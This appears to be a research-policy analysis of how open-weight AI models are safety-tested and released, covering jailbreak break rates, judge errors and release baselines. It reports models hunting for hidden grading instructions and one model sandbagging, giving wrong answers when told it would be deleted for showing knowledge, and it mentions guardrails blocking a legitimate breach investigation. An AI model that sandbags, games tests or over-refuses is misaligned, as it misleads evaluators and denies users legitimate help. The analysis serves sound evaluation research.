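A model trained on data with certain information filtered out may still be able to find and use that information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions along with passages containing the answers, the models did well. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such passages, so it and filtering complement each other. But when the researchers both retrained the models and gave them the passages, all of the defenses failed.

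Their partial answer to this problem is that if a model has to search for dangerous information, a person could search for it directly, so the model adds less. That is true of a simple fact on a public web page, but it is less convincing for a long technical job, where the model can also choose what to read, explain it and combine it with other material. In the study of novices described earlier, people with AI models were about four times as accurate on biology problems as people with only the internet.

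A very capable model might also work out what the filter removed. Thinking Machines raises this objection, although it is hopeful about filtering and is researching the method. It argues that much dangerous biology consists of specific experimental findings, such as which conditions worked, that a model can't deduce from general principles. This is plausible for isolated facts, but less clear when a model can read the legitimate research around a gap and make a good guess at what is missing. The small models in *Deep Ignorance* were too weak to test this, and in 2026 Thinking Machines still called filtering an open research question.

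The altered gpt-oss comes closest to a test on a large model. OpenAI had filtered the model's training data, but after OpenAI removed its refusals and gave it a web browser, it beat the expert reference on long-form questions about biological threats. It might have done even better without the filter. Checking this would have required OpenAI to train a second gpt-oss on unfiltered data, which would be expensive, and then alter it in the same way.

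## How much does a failed attack say about the risk that remains?

Most published red-teaming results concern the unaltered model, and in Beam's case most of the attacks failed. A failed attack may mean that the model is hard to break, or that the testers gave up too soon, lacked the necessary skill or overlooked a success.

### Counting failed attempts

Suppose each attempt to get harmful help from a model has a 1% chance of success, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but someone who makes 200 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, because the chance that all 200 fail is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

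If a tester makes 200 attempts and all of them fail, the true success rate might be zero, but it might also be 1.5%, since at that rate 200 attempts would all fail about one time in twenty. The 1.5% figure is the usual upper limit at 95% confidence, and three divided by the number of attempts approximates it well. At that rate, which is the pessimistic end of the range, the next 200 attempts would include at least one success about 95% of the time. But even someone who started out thinking every success rate equally likely should, after 200 failures, put the chance of at least one success in the next 200 attempts at about 50%.

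Ruling out an attack success rate of 1% takes about 300 failed attempts in a row, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Some published reports of zero successes are based on far fewer attempts. In one of Gray Swan's tests of Beam as an agent, the model had the opportunity to leak credentials to a fake website and didn't do so in any of five runs. Five failed attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%.

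Reflection hasn't published how its internal red team divided its 2,000 attempts among the 152 combinations of attack family and harm, but an even split, used here as an illustration, would put about 13 in each. If all 13 attempts at one combination failed, its true success rate could still be about 21%. If all 2,000 attempts failed, the upper limit for the average success rate would be 0.15%. That limit still leaves room for a serious weakness, because if one combination worked 21% of the time and the other 151 never worked, the average would be 0.14%.

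These limits also apply only to more attempts of the same kind. Beam scored perfectly on Reflection's fixed agent test, which ran 110 scenarios three times each, so the formula puts the upper limit for harmful compliance below 1%. But in longer runs with a persistent user, Beam complied 14.5% of the time.

### Why real attempts aren't independent

A good tester learns from each refusal, so the hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Testers also repeat themselves, and 50 slight variations on an idea that the model has learned to resist provide little more evidence than one message would. Messages in the same conversation also affect each other, because the model's earlier answers become part of its input.

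Requests also vary in difficulty, which can greatly change the result of repeated attempts. Suppose two models each answer 1% of harmful requests on the first attempt. One has a 1% chance of answering any harmful request on each attempt, so 200 attempts per request would get answers to about 87% of them. The other always answers one request in a hundred and never answers the rest, so 200 attempts would still get answers to only 1%. Testing each request once can't distinguish these models.

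Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, worked out a formula for the cases in between. After *N* attempts at each request, the share of requests that an attacker has broken is approximately:

*share broken ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α)*

Here *C* and *α* depend on how the chance of success varies across requests. When *α* is low, many requests are nearly unbreakable, and extra attempts reduce the unbroken share slowly. Feng and colleagues found that *α* was often below 1 for common attacks, and they used 0.4 in a simulation. At that value, ten times as many attempts reduce the unbroken share to about 40% of what it was. If 60 requests in 100 were still unbroken after 200 attempts, about 24 would be unbroken after 2,000.

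The formula seems to work well. From 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts to within 1.7 percentage points on average, while a simpler method was off by 12 points. They also found that the ranking of attack methods can change as attempts increase. One method was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful by the fifteenth.

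### Beam under automated attack

Reflection reports two measures from Gray Swan's automated attacks on Beam. The attack success rate is the share of individual attempts that produced a harmful answer. The break rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The two can differ widely. If an attacker made 200 attempts in each of 50 scenarios and succeeded exactly once in each of 20 scenarios and never in the other 30, the attack success rate would be 0.2% and the break rate 40%.

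The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that individual attempts rarely succeeded in any area. But the attacker succeeded at least once in most scenarios in cyber, influence operations, general harmful content and prompt injection, and in fewer than half of those in biology and chemistry.

For an open-weight model, the break rate matters more than the attack success rate. A company that hosts a closed model may notice someone making 200 attempts at the same harmful request and close the account, so a low success rate per attempt gives real protection. Nobody monitors a person who runs Beam on their own computer, and that person can try again with almost no effort. Reflection recommends reading the attack success rate as a measure of how often attacks work, not of whether the model can be broken, because the attacker deliberately explores many unpromising approaches.

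Reflection says Beam "held up strongly" in biology and chemistry. That is fair compared with the other areas, but less so in absolute terms. Gray Swan scored strictly, so each break was a fairly complete answer to a request for help with a weapon or another dangerous product. An answer just below the threshold counted as a failed attack, even though it might still be useful to somebody.

The break rate is also imprecise because each of these areas has only 50 scenarios. If 20 of 50 had broken, the true rate for similar scenarios could be from about 28% to 54%. Gray Swan set the limit at 200 attempts, and the break rate would probably be higher after 2,000. Reflection could help outsiders estimate how much higher by publishing the number of successes in each scenario, without naming the scenarios. The estimate would still be rough, because Feng and colleagues' formula assumes independent attempts,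 while Gray Swan's attacker adapts as it goes.

### Comparing one model's rate with another's

Gray Swan's public tracker gives the chance of breaking a model's safeguards in one attempt. For biological misuse, this is 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon, both closed models. For chemical misuse, the chances are 1.4% and 5.7%, respectively. These rates can't be compared with Beam's break rate of just under half, because a single-attempt rate doesn't show how many requests would break after repeated attempts. If GPT-6.2 Astra had the same 2.9% chance of answering each request on each attempt, 200 independent attempts per request would break more than 99% of them. If its failures all came from a few requests, 200 attempts might break hardly any more than one attempt would.

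The attack success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In its tests of Beam, Gray Swan counted each message from the attacker as an attempt. Some messages presumably set up a later request and had little chance of succeeding by themselves, so counting them as failures lowers the rate. Counting each whole conversation as one attempt would give a higher rate for the same behavior.

A model that resists single-message attacks may still fail in longer conversations. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) reports tests by the technology company Cisco on eight open-weight models. Researchers attacked each model first with 1,024 single messages and then through longer conversations. On average, single messages succeeded 13% of the time and conversations 64%. The models' ranking also changed. Single messages worked slightly more often on Google's small Gemma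 model than on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B (15% versus 13%), but conversations worked much less often (26% versus 86%). Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tied at 6.35% for single messages, but conversations succeeded 54% of the time on Phi-4 and 40% on gpt-oss-20b.

These models are now old, and Cisco had a reason to emphasise the danger because it sells products that protect against such attacks. Chang and colleagues also warn that their automated judge may have made mistakes in both directions, but those mistakes would have to be huge to explain a fivefold difference. A buyer who compared these models only on single messages would have learned very little about how they behave in a conversation.

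*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack works better, come from comparing unlike things or from measurements that don't capture what they are meant to. It draws on measurement theory from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to ask whether two scores measure the same quality. For red teaming, this means checking that two attack success rates involve the same requests, the same amount of effort and the same definition of success before calling one model safer.

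According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, developers have no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. The Safety Index, a new public ranking in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines four public tests with one of Artificial Analysis' own. A model scores higher both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, which is useful to a company choosing a chatbot. But because a model can score well partly by being helpful, the index doesn't indicate how long the model's safeguards would withstand a determined attacker.

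### Errors in judging

A person or a program has to decide whether each attack succeeded. Reflection's in-house judge agreed with the human majority 91.5% of the time, but the humans also disagreed among themselves. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the humans scored 0.6 when they had to distinguish every kind of response and 0.8 when refusing and redirecting counted as the same. The judge also scored 0.8 against the human majority, so it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

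That is a respectable result, but the remaining 8.5% is nearly as large as Beam's 11.1% failure rate on harmful requests. The failure rate would still be roughly right if the judge erred about equally often in each direction. If all its errors went one way, which is unlikely, the true rate could be below 3% or close to 20%.

The judge's errors matter more when successful attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and the judge is right 91.5% of the time about both successes and failures. It will catch about nine successes and wrongly flag about 84 failures, so the reported success rate will be 9% instead of 1%. A person can check the 93 flagged answers and discard the false alarms, but few people would read the other 907 to find the one success the judge missed.

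The break rate is especially sensitive to false alarms, because a single one marks a scenario as broken. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a hundred, it would mark 87% of scenarios as broken after 200 attempts at each, even on a model that never gave harmful help. Reflection's staff reviewed the harmful answers that its own attack programs found, but Reflection doesn't mention a similar review of Gray Swan's results. The figure of "most scenarios" in cyber may therefore be too high, though probably not by much, because Gray Swan's judge scored answers against several specific criteria, and a plain refusal would be unlikely to pass many of them.

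### Different prompts and different attackers

Testers can also get different results by asking different questions. Beam refused or redirected 83.3% of harmful biology requests in Reflection's own conversations, but 64.6% on BioTIER. Both figures are correct, because a refusal rate always depends on the set of requests used to measure it. Feng and colleagues likewise say that their formula's values describe a set of requests under one kind of attack and may change if the requests change.

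The test setting also affects how often a model refuses. When Reflection reran its harmful requests with web search switched on, Beam refused slightly less often. Reflection also tried ten adversarial instructions in the part of the prompt that a developer normally controls, and concluded that these may have a larger effect. Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls that part of the prompt, so such instructions are an ordinary condition of use and arguably belong in the headline result.

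A weak attacker can make any model look strong. Gray Swan's tracker includes figures from a public contest in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. About 2.8% of the messages succeeded, but only 1,179 of the people, roughly one in four, broke a model. Some of the others may have tried for a few minutes and left. Still, a company that hired five of these contestants at random would have about a one in five chance of getting nobody who had succeeded. It could then report many hours of red-teaming without a break, more because of its testers than because of the model.

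Capability tests have the same problem. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. Readers can tell which only if the developer describes the test, which it often doesn't. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly reached the top of the publicly described biology benchmarks, while the methods and results of most other evaluations were very opaque. Developers may have good reasons to withhold dangerous details, but outsiders then can't check the tests that are still hard enough to be informative.

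### Models that recognise a test

A model may detect that it is being tested, which testers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. It might refuse more often and look safer than it is in ordinary use. Or it might comply with a harmful request because it treats the situation as unreal, and so look more dangerous than it is.

Reflection used another model to search Beam's reasoning and answers for remarks about being in a test. In most of the in-house safety tests, such remarks were about as common as in Beam's responses to ordinary prompts from WildChat, and much less common than they were for Inkling. The exception was the jailbreak test, where Beam's output sometimes included remarks that the user was trying to get around its rules. Reflection thinks this may be a good thing, since recognising a jailbreak could help a model resist it.

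The comparison is useful evidence that the test conversations weren't obviously artificial. But it can detect only awareness that the model puts into words, and Reflection acknowledges that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

Beam was not the only model that searched for grading information during SecureBio's DNA design tasks. Three models passed every completed attempt at one of these tasks. Inkling searched for hidden instructions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash speculated about the grader but rarely searched, and GLM-5.2 hardly mentioned grading. Searching evidently didn't determine which models scored well, but it does show that some models treat a task as a test to pass. If the test environment had accidentally contained the answers, those models would have received scores they hadn't earned.

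Models can also do worse on tests on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. In one experiment, Reflection told Beam that it would be deleted if it turned out to have advanced knowledge, then checked whether it gave wrong answers to hide what it knew. Beam did this often enough for Reflection to measure, while GLM-5.3-Flash, a model of similar size, did not. A monitoring model could identify Beam's sandbagging with high accuracy. Reflection's descriptions of its weapons and hacking tests don't mention such a threat, so there is no particular reason to think Beam hid its abilities there. But the experiment shows that Beam can sandbag, so a low score on a capability test is more convincing when someone has checked the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging.

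### Conditions that few tests cover

One obvious gap in testing for weapons, child safety and cyber risks alike is language, because a model trained mostly on English refusals may answer the same request in another language. Reflection reports no safety results by language, and it limited its sample of ordinary WildChat prompts to English. Thinking Machines tested Inkling in 17 languages and found the results in line with those of other open-weight models. But without separate figures for each language, an average could hide a weakness in one of them, as in the example of the 152 combinations above.

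Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling's ability to take in images and audio made harmful abilities easier to use. It makes sense to ask this separately, because a person who can't describe a technical problem in words may be able to photograph it. A model that accepts pictures could therefore help people who would get nothing useful from a text-only model with the same knowledge. Reflection used only text in its biology and child-safety tests.

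The testing is also weak on long tasks. Reflection's agent safety suite leaves out CBRN and cyber offense. Reflection tested Beam's ability in long biology and hacking tasks, but those tests weren't designed to measure whether Beam would refuse a malicious user. Gray Swan's work might have filled part of the gap for cyber, because Reflection lists help with attacks through a coding agent among that work's aims. But the cyber misuse test Reflection describes in detail uses only text. In the areas the suite covers, the simulated user had at most 15 turns, while a real user could continue for days.

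Testers have begun to combine tools. In the Screening Evasion task, Beam could run code and search both DNA sequence databases and the web. Most other tests gave it one kind of tool or none. Adding up the results of separate tests doesn't show what a model can do with several tools at once, because a model with a browser can find information it lacks, and one that can also run code can check whether what it found works.

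Later changes to the model are harder to test. Reflection tested compressed copies of Beam, and their refusal rates for weapons and cyber requests differed from the original's by less than two percentage points. But fine-tuning can change a model much more than compression does. A developer can't test every fine-tuned version other people will make, but it could test a few typical ones.

### From a break rate to a risk

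Red teaming measures only how likely an attacker is to get help from the model. Even if a developer had measured this break rate perfectly, a rough estimate of the remaining risk would also require the number of people who would try to use the model for an attack, the chance that its help would turn a failed attempt into a successful one, and the chance that somebody or something else would stop them.

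How well a refusal rate predicts misuse of an open-weight model depends on who is using it. The rate may be a fair guide to what happens when someone types a few angry requests and gives up. But someone who retrains the model, or downloads a copy that another person has retrained, has a close to 100% chance of getting an answer, whatever the original refusal rate. Halving the rate of successful attacks could therefore greatly reduce misuse by impulsive people but have no effect on an organised group.

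James Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes before testing starts, much as medical researchers publish a plan before running a trial. The table applies these attributes to two of Beam's tests. Zhang's work doesn't cover Beam, and some entries are inferences from Reflection's descriptions of the tests.

| Attribute | Reflection's trial with novices | Gray Swan's automated weapons tests |
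|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Can use a chatbot | Skilled at getting around refusals, but doesn't alter the model |
| Prior domain knowledge | No scientific background | Enough to be stuck on one particular step |
| Organisational capacity | One person working alone | Not stated |
| Operational infrastructure | No laboratory | Not stated |
| Financial capacity | Not stated | Not stated |
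| Time horizon | Five hours | Up to 200 messages per scenario |

A small team with a year, some money and a member who has worked in a laboratory fits neither column. Such a team is rarer than a curious novice but much more likely to succeed, so it may account for a large share of the risk. Reflection's two tests also can't be combined into one estimate, because they cover different kinds of people. The trial suggests that novices get little from Beam in an afternoon, and Gray Swan's tests suggest that a persistent, skilled questioner gets a lot, but neither result shows what the small team could do.

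To get a risk estimate from the completed table, someone would still have to judge how many people fit each profile and want to cause harm. The evidence for that comes from criminology and intelligence work, not from testing a model. Even without that estimate, stating the profile would stop readers from applying a result about one kind of attacker to another.

Materials and defences matter as much as skill. Someone with correct instructions for a weapon still can't build it without the ingredients, and an exploit fails if the target company has already installed the fix. A model can therefore become more or less dangerous after release even if the model itself stays the same. Thinking Machines also considers whether society is ready for a model, for example whether organisations can patch their systems early and catch attacks in progress, but says it hasn't yet worked out how to measure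 that readiness.

Attackers can also move between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by FAR.AI, describes what follows a refusal as a race to see whether the attacker first gives up, gets noticed by security staff, or finds a model weak enough to break. With open weights, the attacker can work at home without alerting security staff. A developer that tests its own model thoroughly learns how much that model would help an attacker, but not whether a refusal would end the attempt or send the attacker to another model.

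### What an imperfect test can establish

A successful attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one. Once a person has confirmed that the model gave harmful help, objections about sample size or independence don't change that finding. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Similarly, after extensive testing of Claude Opus 4.6 that month, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that the model might help a moderately well-funded state weapons programme.

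Krueger's statement is a little too strong if it means that we learn nothing from failed attacks. Three hundred independent failures rule out a 1% success rate for that kind of attack, and an attacker who has to make thousands of attempts may give up. Someone could accept every criticism in this section and still want developers to test more. Most of the problems have practical remedies, such as making more attempts, hiring better attackers, checking the judge's verdicts by hand and publishing the counts. Thinking Machines calls safety testing "an imperfect but essential proxy" for what a model can do in the real world, which seems about right.

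Faults that testers find are also worth fixing even if others remain. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra covered only a small part of biology, yet they exposed missing refusals that OpenAI restored before release.

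## Is "no worse than existing open models" a sufficient test for release?

No test can prove that a model is safe to publish, so OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Reflection took the easier approach of comparing gpt-oss, Inkling and Beam with models that anyone could already download. Each company found little or no extra danger and concluded that releasing its model would add little risk.

This argument is good but limited. An attacker who can already download a model that helps with a virus gains almost nothing from a second, equally capable one, while other people may gain a lot. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that open weights let researchers inspect a model, attack it and make it safer, and that they spread the benefits of AI widely. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, goes further in *The Future is for Everyone*. He calls a balance of power the foundation of safety and rejects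 the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it. If he is right, keeping a model closed also creates a safety risk.

The three developers relied on the comparison to different degrees. OpenAI relied on it more than in its earlier releases because the company could do little after publishing the weights. But it also checked that the altered gpt-oss stayed below o3, which it had already rated below its "High" level. Thinking Machines wrote that not advancing the frontier of dangerous ability is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its accessibility or the ease of customising it would make harmful abilities easier to use.

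Reflection built the comparison with existing open models into its ratings. Read literally, its definition of "Critical" for cyber offense doesn't cover a model capable of a catastrophic attack if another downloadable model could do the same.

### Fifteen points in five releases

Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, and every developer releases a model only if it scores at most 3 points more than the best open one. Each release can then raise the baseline for the next. The first developer could release a model that scores 43, the second one that scores 46, and the fifth one that scores 55, a total rise of 15 points without anyone breaking the rule. If 50 were the score at which a model let novices do serious harm, the fourth release, at 52, would have exceeded that threshold, and its developer could truthfully report an increase of only 3 points.

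Few developers would write down a rule that lets each new model score slightly higher than existing ones on tests of dangerous capabilities, but measurement error has much the same effect. Wallace and colleagues note that the confidence intervals on some of OpenAI's tests were several points wide. A developer whose model scores 3 points higher than its competitors can therefore report no clear difference, and the next developer can do the same with a model that scores 3 points higher still.

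In 2025, Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could otherwise reach high or critical levels "without any clear step change". They also expected that even small open models might eventually reach OpenAI's High level if progress continued.

One fix would be to compare each new model with the best open model available on a fixed date. If that model scored 40 and the limit were 5 points above it, a first release scoring 43 would pass and a second scoring 46 would fail. Developers could still argue for a new baseline, but they would have to do so openly instead of getting one automatically with every release.

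### What an equal score can hide

A new model can easily match existing ones when their safeguards are weak. Beam's refusal rate on BioTIER's dangerous prompts could have fallen by almost half and still matched the rates of ten of the other 12 models in Reflection's comparison. Such a drop would have mattered mainly for casual users who give up after a refusal.

Refusals can also make a cautious model look less capable than a compliant one, so a fair comparison has to get around them in every model. OpenAI tried this by retraining gpt-oss and using jailbreaks on the other open models. Reflection reports no test with refusals removed, and since Beam refuses more than most of its competitors, its scores may understate its ability relative to theirs.

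An open model can also become more capable after release. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and the score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Anyone with GLM-5.2's weights could have tried the same, although few people have Z.ai's training environments or budget. Existing models may therefore already be more useful to attackers than their scores suggest, which helps the case for releasing another, but the new model may also be more useful to them than its scores suggest.

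Two models with equal scores may also be good at different things. Suppose one model can do the first ten tasks on a 20-task test and another can do the last ten. Releasing the second would let an attacker who downloads both do all 20, even though each model scores only 50%. Real models overlap much more than this, but Reflection's results show that the best model in one area of biology is often not the best in another. Developers could check for this by reporting how many tasks their model completes that no open model has completed before.

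A comparison with existing models can also overlook how much computing a model needs. Reflection concludes that Beam does not increase the "scale, sophistication, and accessibility" of biological misuse relative to a comparable open model. In the same report, it advertises that Beam needs three to four times less computing than many models of its class. That probably matters little for biological weapons, because an attacker is far more likely to run out of skill or materials than computing time.

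For hacking, a low price can matter a great deal, and comparing models' success rates per attempt doesn't account for it. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that one full attempt at its simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt had a 1% chance of success with either model. An attacker with $1,000 could make 21 attempts with GLM-5.2 and would have a 19% chance of at least one success. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the attacker could make 840 attempts and would almost certainly succeed at least once.

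The argument is much weaker when developers compare their models with ones that haven't been released yet. Suppose five companies each have an unreleased model that scores 15 points above the best open one. Each expects the others to release theirs, decides that its own release will make no difference, and goes ahead. The baseline rises 15 points, even though all five might have waited if they had expected the others to wait. OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Reflection avoided this mistake by comparing their models with ones people could already download.

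### Fixed limits and Meta's decision on Muse Spark

A fixed limit on dangerous ability stays the same when somebody releases a stronger model. Meta applied one to Muse Spark, which it launched as a closed model in April 2026. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the model's "high risk" rating for chemical and biological threats meant Meta could deploy it only once safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower".

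Meta trained Muse Spark to refuse dangerous requests, set up ways to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitored users' behavior over longer periods. It then judged the remaining risk acceptable and released the model inside its Meta AI assistant. Detection and monitoring work only while Meta runs the model, so Meta could hardly have given an open release the same rating. It may also have had commercial reasons for not releasing the weights.

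Meta's private test results show how a fixed limit and a comparison with open models can lead to different decisions. The table compares Muse Spark with the strongest of three open-weight models that Meta tested but didn't name.

| Test of obstacles to an attack | Muse Spark | Strongest open model |
|---|---|---|
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Operational execution | 92.0 | 92.0 |

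On these figures, Muse Spark was no riskier than an existing open model in biology and operational execution, but clearly riskier in chemistry. It was high risk under Meta's limit, and the open model might well have been too if Meta had rated it. A strict limit could therefore keep a model closed even when releasing it would add little risk in biology. Supporters of limits can reply that such a result is still useful because it shows everyone that existing models have become dangerous. A developer that only compares its model with existing ones would not discover this.

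Meta later changed course. In September, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta still planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 but hadn't decided about the stronger version 1.3. On 15 October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2. The model has 816 billion parameters and can run on two desktop Macs, so a user doesn't need a hosting company that might notice misuse.

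Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model had additional safety training and met the company's thresholds for release. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". For an open-weight model, the full report should come before release, since outsiders who find a flaw in the evaluation afterwards can no longer affect the decision.

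Meta had judged the first Muse Spark too dangerous to deploy without safeguards, and the announcement also does not explain how version 1.2, presumably at least as capable, met the thresholds without central monitoring. Meta may have measured a lower level of dangerous ability in version 1.2. The thresholds may have changed, since the framework now has a different name, or Meta may have taken account of what other open models could do. It may also have relied on the extra safety training, but that would be the weakest justification because the same announcement recommends software for training the model further.

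Fixed limits are hard to set because nobody knows what test score marks the point of real danger. Comparing models with non-AI tools avoids part of this difficulty. If people with a search engine and textbooks score 30 on the imaginary test above, the five releases score 13, 16, 19, 22 and 25 points higher. This comparison makes the accumulated increase visible, although it can't show how much of the 25 points the fifth developer is responsible for.

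A developer could report how its model compares with both non-AI tools and the best open model. Comparing it properly with non-AI tools would require trials with people, which are slow and expensive. But a few trials could serve many developers, because the group without AI doesn't need to be tested again for every new model.

### Holding back and the case of GLM-5.3

Keeping a model closed doesn't necessarily make the world safer. If Reflection had withheld Beam, people who wanted an open model could have downloaded Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, which both refuse far fewer dangerous biology requests. Withholding models can also hurt honest users. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests.

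These drawbacks are a good reason to release a model similar to those already available, but a much weaker reason to release one that is clearly more capable, because withholding it gives defenders extra time.

GLM-5.3 was clearly ahead of other open models in hacking. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, 22 points above Kimi K3 but well below Claude Mythos 5 (78.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (76.5%). Z.ai had rewarded the model for finding security flaws but hadn't intended to make it so much better at exploiting them. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that, according to Z.ai's model card, these abilities developed faster than expected, with larger gains at the later stages of an attack.

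Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights until 28 August while selected security partners tried the model in controlled environments. *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, quotes the company as saying it added two weeks of comprehensive security evaluation because of the model's advanced cyber abilities.

The delay seems to have changed the model's abilities very little. The CyberGym and ExploitBench scores in the model card are identical to those from the launch, so either Z.ai left the abilities alone or it didn't repeat the tests. It may have strengthened the refusals, but users can remove those. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people would modify or use the model after release. Its licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer GLM-5.3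 as a service to others, so the requirement will apply to few criminals.

Two weeks may still have helped some defenders. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. But many organisations need months to update their systems. By October, independent testers had used GLM-5.3 to turn newly published Firefox fixes into working attacks.

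OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned three days after the launch that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so he had an interest in saying this. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 did not take full control of the target using any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. Kimi K3's result is weak reassurance about GLM-5.3, which scored much higher on the same benchmark.

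GLM-5.3 would have failed a "no worse than existing open models" test in cyber, but once Z.ai had published it, it became one of the existing open models. The next developer could then compare its model with a score of 54% instead of 32%. In practice, the most permissive developer sets the baseline for all the others. Özcan and colleagues described in 2025 how one company can freely publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release openly. The more cautious company then loses much of its reason to wait.

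### Releasing a model in stages

Thinking Machines proposes replacing the single release decision with a series of smaller ones. A developer would first give a limited group monitored access to the model through its own servers, then open that access to the public, and publish the weights only if the evidence supported it. Before publishing the weights, the developer could also let customers fine-tune the model on its servers. This would give them much of the benefit of open weights while still letting the developer watch for misuse and revoke access.

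Each stage would also give a particular group time with the model. Defenders could use it to find and fix weaknesses, as Anthropic's partners did with Claude Mythos Preview before its wider release. Vetted researchers could study the weights directly. Public access would then reveal kinds of misuse the testers hadn't thought of. A model that seemed too risky at one stage could stay there until defenses improved.

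This is a better plan than deciding everything on the day of release, mainly because the developer can reverse every step except publishing the weights. Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 had some of the same features, but the company announced a two-week timetable at the start, whereas under Thinking Machines' proposal the timetable would depend on the findings.

Thinking Machines hasn't yet said what evidence is needed to move between stages, how to treat uncertainty or how to measure society's readiness. It lists these as open questions and plans to publish a more detailed framework with conditions for stopping. Until it does, a developer could pass through every stage and still make the final decision by comparing its model with the open models available at the time. Each release would then still raise the baseline for the next, only more slowly.

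Monitored access can also miss patient attackers, who have good reason to behave well while the developer is watching and wait for the weights to be released. A rival may publish an equally capable model in the meantime. Thinking Machines accepts that developers must move through the stages quickly for what defenders learn to stay relevant. The company also has a commercial interest in the proposal, which recommends hosted fine-tuning services like its Tinker product.

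### Evidence of real misuse

The best-documented misuse of open-weight models is by offenders who have altered image generators to produce child sexual abuse material. Evidence about cyberattacks is more recent and harder to interpret. In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. "Open-source" may refer to the software that directed the model, in which case the model could have been closed.

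On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. The centre thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

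The release of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August may not explain this rise, because attackers could already download Kimi K3 and several DeepSeek models, and some evidently preferred resold access. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 closed, many of the same people would probably have used something else. Investigators may not be able to determine whether the release contributed, because a developer has no record of what attackers do with a model on their own computers.

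The centre's account offers little evidence about whether any particular release was a mistake, but it does offer some real-world evidence of the ratchet. Each developer may be able to argue that its own model made no difference, even though the growing supply of cheap, capable models plausibly did. The account is also a reason to include price in any comparison of models, since low cost helped make these attacks persistent.

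None of these reports concerns biological or chemical weapons. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The lack of observed misuse is some evidence about the safety of the models available at the time, but much weaker evidence about those released since.

### Who can require tests or block a release

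The European Union has the clearest legal power over open releases. Its AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some duties, but as Constantin explains, the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and regulators can also designate other models as having it. Developers must test these models, including with adversarial attacks, and reduce the risks they find. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Recalling an open-weight model could end official downloads but couldn't retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

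This threshold doesn't rise when other companies release stronger models, but it measures training computation, which is only a rough guide to danger. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. By that rule, Beam's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Reflection's later training adds to that total, but it's unclear whether it adds enough to reach the threshold.

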